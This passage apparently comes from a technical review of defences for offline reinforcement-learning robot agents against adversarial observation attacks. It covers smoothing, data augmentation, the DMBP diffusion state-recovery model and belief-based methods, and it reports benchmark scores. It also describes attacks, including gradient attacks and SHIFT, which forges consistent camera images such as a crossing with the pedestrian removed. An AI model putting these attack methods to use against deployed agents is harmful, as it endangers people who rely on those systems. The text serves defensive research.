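Training for 500,000 steps took 3.05 hours without a defence, 4.55 with the actor defence and 5.56 with the critic defence. The critic defence increased training time by 82% but produced a smaller gain than the actor defence.

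### Altered and synthetic records

Another way to smooth an agent is to change its training data. In S4RL (2022), Sinha, Mandlekar and Garg trained offline agents on slightly altered copies of the recorded states. One version adds normal noise:

s* = s + N(0, 0.1²)

S4RL smooths the critic indirectly by making it fit similar values for s and its altered copies, with no explicit penalty on changes in output. Yang and colleagues added S4RL to PBRL and found slightly better robustness on Walker2d and little effect on HalfCheetah. They point out that S4RL doesn't correct the high values that may spread to altered states.

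Boundary-aware data augmentation, the method that Gao and colleagues propose, creates whole synthetic transitions instead. For each recorded state, it finds a nearby one and moves a random fraction α of the way towards it:

s* = s + α(s_near − s)

The method mixes the actions, rewards and next states in the same proportion. The temporal version takes the neighbour from the step before or after, and the spatial version searches the whole dataset for one. Each training batch is half real and half synthetic.

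Let d be the largest difference between the two states in any coordinate. The method draws α between 0 and d, with a cap that starts at 0.2 and declines during training. If d is 0.1, α is at most 0.1, and the synthetic state differs from the recorded one by at most 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. These limits keep the synthetic data realistic. Gao and colleagues prove that the possible error in the transitions grows with the distance between the mixed states, and blending two distant postures could produce a movement that no robot can make. But where records lie close together, the limits also confine the synthetic states to a much smaller space than an attacker with a budget of 0.025 can reach.

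In tests on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, the benefit under noise was small. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, the spatial version raised TD3+BC's score from 42.2 to 44.6, IQL's from 42.0 to 43.0 and that of the four-critic algorithm ANQ from 41.3 to 42.3. Training with S4RL's noise gave 43.5, 41.7 and 41.7, respectively. Most of these differences are no larger than the standard deviation between training runs.

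The gradient attacks on IQL again used either the victim's own network or an undefended substitute.

| Attack | Network used by the attacker | Plain IQL | IQL with spatial augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 15 steps | Own | 50.2 | 51.4 |
| I-FGSM, 15 steps | Own | 6.2 | 12.4 |
| I-FGSM, 30 steps | Own | 3.8 | 9.0 |
| PGD, 15 steps | Substitute | 53.1 | 55.1 |
| I-FGSM, 15 steps | Substitute | 11.1 | 16.3 |
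| I-FGSM, 30 steps | Substitute | 3.9 | 14.0 |

Under the strongest attacks, the score doubled or tripled, but only from near zero. IQL with spatial augmentation scored 88.3 without an attack, so a score of 9.0 is still a loss of about 90%. The larger gain against the 30-step substitute attack may be partly an artefact, because the substitute was trained without augmentation and may have resembled plain IQL more than it resembled the defended agent. An attacker who knew about the defence could train the substitute with augmentation too.

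The method's clearer benefit is for small datasets. The spatial version raised ANQ's total score over 12 datasets from 529.6 to 620.8 when training used a tenth of the usual data and there was no attack. With full datasets, the total rose by only about 1.5%. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method adds little where the data already have good coverage.

### The cost without an attack

A deployed agent may spend most of its time without an attacker, so a defence that slows it down permanently may not be worthwhile. Boundary-aware augmentation did not slow agents down in the tests on full datasets, but the other defences had mixed results.

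RORL's high benchmark score and its strong results under attack come from different agents, so the score does not show that this robustness leaves performance without an attack unharmed. The benchmark agents averaged 85.7 over 15 datasets without an attack, compared with 82.9 for EDAC as originally published, which used up to 50 critics, and 71.2 for EDAC with ten. They trained with smoothing ranges of only 0.001 to 0.01, while the agents tested against attack budgets up to 0.3 trained with ranges of 0.01 to 0.07. Yang and colleagues also attacked the benchmark agents on six datasets with budgets up to 0.05, and RORL's scores usually fell more slowly than those of EDAC and SAC-10.

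The benefit also does not extend to every task. On data from a simulated robotic hand, RORL was among the top two of eight algorithms in six of twelve tests without an attack. In a ball-moving test with expert data, it scored 47.8, while plain imitation scored 101.3.

The actor defence for TD3+BC lowered performance most on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data. The score without an attack fell from 91.9 to 66.9, and the score under an attack using the agent's own critic fell from 40.2 to 38.5. Because the defence lowered the starting score so much, the share of it that the agent kept under attack still rose from 44% to 58%. This measure can therefore make a defence look successful even when the agent scores lower both with and without an attack.

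Li and colleagues found that training online against a strong attacker lowered the return without an attack by 32% on Hopper, 72% on HalfCheetah and 68% on Ant. But it raised the lowest return under attack from 79 to 1,001 on Hopper, from −213 to 1,079 on HalfCheetah and from −3,107 to 1,648 on Ant. No smoothing result for offline agents shows a gain or a loss that large, though the results can't be compared directly because the robots, budgets and attackers differ.

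Whether the trade-off is unavoidable depends on which false states the attacker can show. In the three-state example of Zhang and colleagues, the attacker can make one state look like another that requires a different action, so every policy has to give something up. Li and colleagues consider an attacker who can use only false states with the same best action as the true one. Against that attacker, a policy can be the best both with and without an attack. Training doesn't fully achieve this in practice, but Li and colleagues report better results when they vary the attacker's strength during training. An offline version would also have to rely on a dataset that may not show which action is best.

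### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A defence can look strong because it was tested with an attack designed for a different agent. The studies of RORL and TD3+BC avoided the simplest form of this mistake by computing new false observations against each defended agent. Gao and colleagues did the same by attacking each agent through its own network. Smoothing also adds no separate filter that an attacker could overlook, so an ordinary gradient attack on the actor already accounts for the defence.

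An attacker can still exploit how the smoothing was done. During training, RORL looks for harmful neighbours among at most 20 random draws. On Walker2d, it was nearly immune to an action-difference attack that searches in a similar way, picking the worst of 50 random draws. It scored 91.0 under this attack, compared with 94.1 under plain noise. Its score fell to 56.9 when the attack used the stronger gradient search. Training with gradients did not fix this, as the two versions of RORL performed about equally well.

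Of the attacks in the TD3+BC tests, the one using a newly fitted critic is closest to an attack designed against the defended agent, because the attacker trains the critic on a recording of that agent's behaviour. The actor defence brought no average benefit against this attack. Yang and colleagues did not test RORL against such a critic. RORL's own critics are smoother than EDAC's, so they may already guide an attacker fairly well, but nobody has measured how much a new critic would strengthen the attack.

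None of the three studies used an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. Smoothing limits how far one false observation can shift one action, but such an attacker could still combine many small shifts to make the robot fall. The scores reported for smoothed offline agents are therefore upper limits on what those agents would score against the strongest attacker with the same budget.

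## Recovering the true state before the agent acts

Unlike smoothing, which changes the agent's networks, state recovery leaves the trained actor unchanged and cleans each observation before the actor receives it. This is possible because a robot's state depends heavily on its previous state and last action. If the last torque should have brought the torso's lean to about 0.40, a reading of 0.45 is suspect, even though it would be normal at another moment.

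Yang and Xu built DMBP (Diffusion Model-Based Predictor) to recover the true state before an offline-trained agent acts. It learns from recorded trajectories alone, without rewards or a simulator. It also doesn't depend on a particular actor, so they could use the same model with agents trained by five different algorithms.

### How a diffusion model removes noise

A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to undo random noise. During training, the program takes a clean example x and mixes it with noise at one of K levels:

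x_k = √ᾱ_k · x + √(1 − ᾱ_k) · e

Each coordinate of e comes from a standard normal distribution. The number ᾱ_k is close to 1 at the lowest level and falls as k rises, so higher levels contain more noise. The network predicts e from x_k and k, and training reduces the squared error of that prediction. The trained network can then remove the noise it predicts in small steps, from level k down to a clean example.

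DMBP uses only ten noise levels because it starts from an observation that is already near the true state, whereas image generators start from pure noise and need many. Even at the highest level, the noise is mild, with a standard deviation of about 0.16 under the published settings. DMBP's network also receives the robot's last action and last four states. Without them, it could detect only whether a reading looks normal in general.

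### One step at deployment

Suppose the robot's true lean is 0.40 and the attacker reports 0.45. DMBP then works as follows:

1. It collects the false observation, the last action, and its own estimates of the previous four states.
2. It treats the observation as a clean state plus noise of level k, and multiplies it by √ᾱ_k to match the training data.
3. The network predicts the noise. The program removes part of it and adds a little fresh noise, which gives a version at level k − 1. It repeats this down to level 0.
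4. It runs 50 copies of this process in parallel and averages the results. The average might put the lean at 0.41.
5. The actor chooses an action for this estimated state, and DMBP stores the estimate and the action for the next time step.

The calculation in the third step is

s^(i−1) = s^(i)/√α_i − β_i/√(α_i(1 − ᾱ_i)) × predicted noise + √β̃_i × fresh noise

Here β_i is the share of noise that training adds at level i, α_i is 1 − β_i, and ᾱ_i is the product of the α values up to that level. The size of the fresh noise, β̃_i, is calculated from the same values, and the last step adds no fresh noise. A single copy might end in a posture unlike any in the data. Averaging 50 copies reduces the random part of the error by a factor of about seven.

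All this adds computation to each action. With ten levels and 50 copies, DMBP evaluates its network 500 times before the actor runs once. A graphics processor can handle the 50 copies together, but the ten levels must run one after another. A robot that acts 100 times a second would have less than a millisecond for each level.

### When each estimate feeds the next

DMBP relies on its own earlier estimates because it has no access to the true past states, so a mistake at one step can distort the next. In a simple filter, for example, each estimate might be 20% new reading and 80% prediction from the previous estimate. If the prediction carries an old error forward unchanged, the error shrinks by a fifth at every step. But small differences grow when a robot is close to falling. If the prediction multiplies the old error by 1.5, the error grows by a factor of 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 per step, and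 an error of 0.01 becomes 0.38 after 20 steps.

The usual way of training a diffusion model makes matters worse, because the network always receives the true history from the dataset. It never learns what to do with a slightly wrong one. Yang and Xu therefore train DMBP on several consecutive states at once:

loss = ‖f(s̃_t, a_(t−1), true history) − e_t‖² + Σ ‖f(s̃_m, a_(m−1), history with estimates) − e_m‖²

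The function f is the network's noise prediction, s̃ is a state with noise added, and the sum runs over the M − 1 states after t. The history for the first state is correct. The program then uses the predicted noise to estimate that state and puts the estimate, errors included, into the history for the second. Training thus penalises both errors in the current estimate and errors that would spoil later ones.

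On Hopper, M is 6. For the last two of the six states, all four states in the history are estimates, as they are at deployment. Yang and Xu tested the loss on Hopper's expert data, where errors accumulate especially easily. With M = 1, which is ordinary diffusion training, the estimates drifted far from the true states, and longer training made the agent less robust. Raising M above 6 brought hardly any benefit. For HalfCheetah they chose M = 2, so that model is never trained on a history with more than one estimated state.

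### Scores with DMBP

The table lists normalised scores under uniform noise, the action-difference attack and the critic attack, in that order. The budgets are in raw units. The undefended scores of the first four algorithms under the action-difference attack appeared earlier.

| Robot, dataset (budget) | BCQ + DMBP | CQL + DMBP | TD3+BC + DMBP | Diffusion QL + DMBP | RORL alone | RORL + DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
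| HalfCheetah, expert (0.05) | 69.1 / 52.5 / 51.8 | 69.6 / 61.2 / 60.4 | 84.2 / 65.4 / 88.2 | 77.8 / 62.9 / 71.1 | 24.3 / 14.1 / 9.3 | 66.8 / 54.3 / 71.0 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay (0.10) | 40.3 / 29.4 / 36.7 | 46.4 / 46.5 / 46.2 | 46.9 / 36.2 / 44.8 | 46.8 / 34.5 / 38.6 | 39.9 / 22.5 / 34.0 | 61.2 / 62.3 / 63.2 |
| Hopper, expert (0.05) | 66.9 / 53.2 / 62.5 | 95.7 / 73.9 / 58.7 | 84.0 / 60.3 / 95.7 | 84.4 / 37.1 / 59.2 | 85.3 / 36.6 / 79.8 | 81.9 / 59.0 / 59.4 |
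| Hopper, medium-replay (0.10) | 68.9 / 37.5 / 18.3 | 95.9 / 88.9 / 87.5 | 65.4 / 64.3 / 80.5 | 94.9 / 38.3 / 62.5 | 80.7 / 51.6 / 98.3 | 103.5 / 97.5 / 103.2 |
| Walker2d, expert (0.10) | 110.4 / 70.5 / 105.6 | 106.0 / 97.6 / 102.4 | 110.0 / 69.7 / 105.5 | 109.4 / 88.2 / 102.4 | 95.1 / 61.9 / 91.8 | 97.2 / 83.8 / 89.3 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay (0.15) | 54.9 / 43.4 / 30.3 | 78.1 / 78.4 / 78.5 | 83.6 / 70.8 / 76.4 | 91.1 / 66.1 / 68.0 | 89.9 / 81.9 / 82.3 | 88.7 / 90.5 / 89.6 |

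DMBP raised the score under the action-difference attack in all 30 combinations of algorithm, robot and dataset, and under the critic attack in 27. Averaged over the six pairs of robot and dataset, the score under the action-difference attack rose from 15.6 to 61.1 for TD3+BC and from 30.0 to 74.4 for CQL. Without an attack, the averages were 87.7 and 89.1, so DMBP recovered roughly two-thirds of the loss for TD3+BC and three-quarters for CQL. These gains are far larger than those from smoothing TD3+BC in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, though the attacks and budgets differed.

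Under the action-difference attack, RORL averaged 44.8 alone and 74.6 with DMBP. With DMBP, CQL and TD3+BC each beat RORL alone in five of the six rows. The exception was Walker2d's medium-replay data, where RORL alone beat all four other algorithms with DMBP.

The comparison may be unfair to RORL. Yang and Xu reproduced the RORL agents themselves, using the settings suggested for each dataset. Those settings probably came from RORL's benchmark agents, which trained with much narrower smoothing ranges than the agents meant to face large attacks. If so, RORL's drop on HalfCheetah's expert data, from 108.5 without an attack to 14.1 with one, would be weak evidence of how well a properly tuned smooth agent could perform.

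How well recovery works also depends on the training data. Under normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.10, TD3+BC with DMBP kept 98% of its unattacked score on HalfCheetah and 89% on Hopper when trained on medium-replay data. When trained on expert data, it kept only 50% on HalfCheetah and 30% on Hopper. DMBP trains on the same recordings as the agent, so recordings that cover a narrow range of states may weaken both. On Walker2d, however, the agent kept about 99% with either dataset.

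The tables include no score for DMBP when the observations are correct. A recovery model always alters its input a little, and an operator who expects few attacks would want to know how much this lowers the agent's score.

Yang and Xu also used the model to fill in missing readings. At each diffusion level, the program keeps the readings from the working sensors, with suitable noise added, and generates the rest. This takes 100 levels instead of ten. Agents trained on medium-replay data lost little performance when one to five readings were missing. An operator who knows which sensor an attacker controls could therefore discard that sensor's readings. This doesn't help against the standard observation attack, which alters every reading.

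### What DMBP needs to know in advance

DMBP's derivation assumes that the agent knows its first state exactly, and in the tests with missing readings, none were missing at the first time step. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (Ada, Martius and colleagues, 2025) lists this reliance on true initial states as one of DMBP's limitations. It studies sensors with an unknown offset that stays constant during a run and changes between runs. If a position sensor reads two metres too far east from the start, the first estimate is wrong and every later reading is consistent with it.

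Their own method, FORL, uses the changes between readings, since a constant offset cancels when one reading is subtracted from the next. If a robot in a maze moves north three steps and then hits a wall, it must have started three steps south of some wall. A diffusion model trained on offline data proposes positions that fit the recent movements, and a forecasting model predicts the current offset from the offsets in earlier runs. FORL combines the two to estimate the true position. But an attacker who changes the error at every step also corrupts the changes between readings, so FORL is better suited to correcting bad calibration than to countering attacks.

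Ada and colleagues also note that the user must set DMBP's number of diffusion steps by hand for each kind and scale of noise. In the published settings, five steps correspond to noise with a standard deviation of about 0.07 and ten steps to about 0.16. Too few steps leave part of the error in place, while too many make DMBP treat accurate readings as noisy and rely too heavily on its history. Engineers can measure the noise of a worn sensor, but they don't know an attacker's perturbation budget, which the attacker can change during a run.

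*ADG* (2025), which proposes a diffusion method for repairing corrupted datasets, points out that DMBP also needs training data without errors. Someone who poisons a dataset could therefore damage both the agent and its recovery model.

### Keeping several possible states

DMBP passes one estimate to the actor. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning Against Adversarial State Perturbations*, instead keep a set of all the states the agent might be in, called its belief. At each step, the algorithm works out which states the agent could have reached from the old set, then discards any that lie more than ε from the new observation:

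new belief = {states reachable from the old belief} ∩ B(observation)

Suppose ε is 0.05 and the first reading of the robot's lean is 0.45, so the true lean is between 0.40 and 0.50. The next action reduces the lean by 0.10, to between 0.30 and 0.40. If the next reading is 0.28, the true lean must also be between 0.23 and 0.33. Only the range from 0.30 to 0.33 satisfies both conditions. The agent then takes the action whose value is best in the worst of the remaining states:

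a = the action that maximises [ lowest Q(s, a) over all s in the belief ]

An exact belief never excludes the true state as long as the attacker stays within the budget, and it doesn't require a correct first observation. The agent needs to know ε and how the environment moves from state to state. For continuous tasks, Sun and Zheng approximate the belief with a recurrent network that produces a handful of guesses, which may not include the true state. They train that network on runs with a random agent and a random attacker, then train the agent online against simulated attacks. The agent chooses from a short list of actions, so a walking robot with continuous torques would need a different version of the method.

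A recovery model may need to recover only part of the state. *Learning Causal States Under Partial Observability and Perturbation* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2025) combines noise removal with a search for the parts of an observation that matter to future rewards. Its method, CaDiff, assumes that an observation already contains several diffusion steps' worth of noise, so it removes more noise than it adds during training. It then learns a compact state in which two observations count as the same if they lead to the same expected reward and distribution of next states. With SAC as the base algorithm, CaDiff earned at least 14.18% more reward than the alternatives on simulated Roboschool robots.

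Those agents learned online, and the noise was random and independent between steps. CaDiff also takes the noise intensity as a setting, so it partly shares DMBP's difficulty with errors of unknown size.

Any method that uses history depends heavily on errors being independent from one reading to the next. Suppose the earlier filter, which gives the new reading 20% weight, makes predictions that carry old errors forward unchanged. Independent noise partly cancels, and the estimate's error settles at a third of the noise in each reading. But if an attacker shifts every reading by ε in the same direction, the estimate is off by 0.89ε after ten steps and eventually by the full ε. A learned recovery model is more flexible and might detect that the readings contradict the robot's movements, but its success against random noise doesn't show that it will.

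### Attackers who plan for the recovery

Yang and Xu's attacker accounted for DMBP by passing each of its 20 random draws through it and choosing the most harmful recovered state. This is a fairer test than attacking the actor alone and hoping that the false observation survives DMBP. But 20 draws are a weak search, as the gradient attacks on EDAC showed. The attack also targeted only the current step and did not try to corrupt the history that later estimates depend on.

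A gradient attack on DMBP would take a lot of computation, because it would have to trace the effect of each reading through ten noisy steps and 50 copies. Work on image classification suggests that this difficulty alone doesn't make a defence secure. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued that existing evaluations of classifiers that clean images with diffusion models were inadequate. The usual attack averages its gradients over many random runs of the cleaning process, which can leave it without a useful direction. Testing each altered image only once also underestimates the risk, because an attacker can resubmit the image and may get a different random outcome. An attacker would also have many attempts against a robot that acts a thousand times in a run.

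Sun and Zheng left open how to design an attacker who manipulates the agent's belief. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) took a step towards one with SHIFT, an attack on agents that see images. SHIFT sets no limit ε on how much the image can change. It uses a diffusion model of its own to generate a false image that fits the recent history, while gradients from the victim's critic push the image towards one that provokes a bad action. Another network, trained to reproduce normal images, keeps the result realistic.

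Suppose an agent is driving a car toward a pedestrian at a crossing. The SHIFT-O attack builds a false image from the true history, with the pedestrian removed. SHIFT-I builds its image from the false history the agent has already seen, and shows the car past the crossing. In both cases the agent drives on. SHIFT-I is especially hard for a recovery model to handle because each false image agrees with the earlier ones, leaving no inconsistency to correct.

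Sun and colleagues assumed an attacker who sees the true state and knows the victim's policy and defences. The victims learned with DQN, an online algorithm for tasks with few possible actions. The table shows average returns over ten runs with an attack at every step.

| Task | No attack | SHIFT-O, no defence | SHIFT-O, DMBP | SHIFT-I, no defence | SHIFT-I, DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | −14.0 | −21.0 | −20.6 |
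| Freeway | 34.1 | 1.2 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 19.2 |
| Doom | 75.4 | −354.0 | −184.8 | −318.0 | −302.0 |
| AirSim (driving) | 40.3 | 9.8 | 20.8 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

DMBP helped against SHIFT-O in every task, but against SHIFT-I it made a clear difference only in Freeway. A defence by Sun and Zheng that combines a pessimistic policy with diffusion did no better against SHIFT-I. In Freeway, that defence worked well against conventional attacks, keeping the return at 28.5 or more, but SHIFT-I cut the return to 10.6 and changed the agent's action in 51% of steps.

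When SHIFT-O attacked only the most important quarter of the steps, the agent with DMBP did much better, scoring 31.0 on Freeway and 65.4 on Doom. SHIFT-I remained about as harmful as before. Between attacks, it keeps showing the agent generated images that follow from the earlier false ones, so the agent never sees a true image. A single trustworthy observation would expose the attack, so a backup sensor that the attacker doesn't control might help more here than a better recovery model.

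These results don't transfer directly to the walking robots. An attacker limited to changing each reading by 0.05 can't make a fallen robot appear upright. The attacker would have to shift DMBP's estimates away from the true state gradually, while the robot's true movements kept bringing the readings back toward it.

Offline agents using DMBP have been tested against random noise, missing readings and the 20-draw attacks. SHIFT has been tested against DMBP only on agents trained online, and its additional test on continuous actions also used an online algorithm, PPO. Yang and Xu's main tests don't include a gradient search through DMBP or an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to exploit DMBP's memory. Both attacks could be run on the existing agents, since the code for DMBP and all five base algorithms is public.
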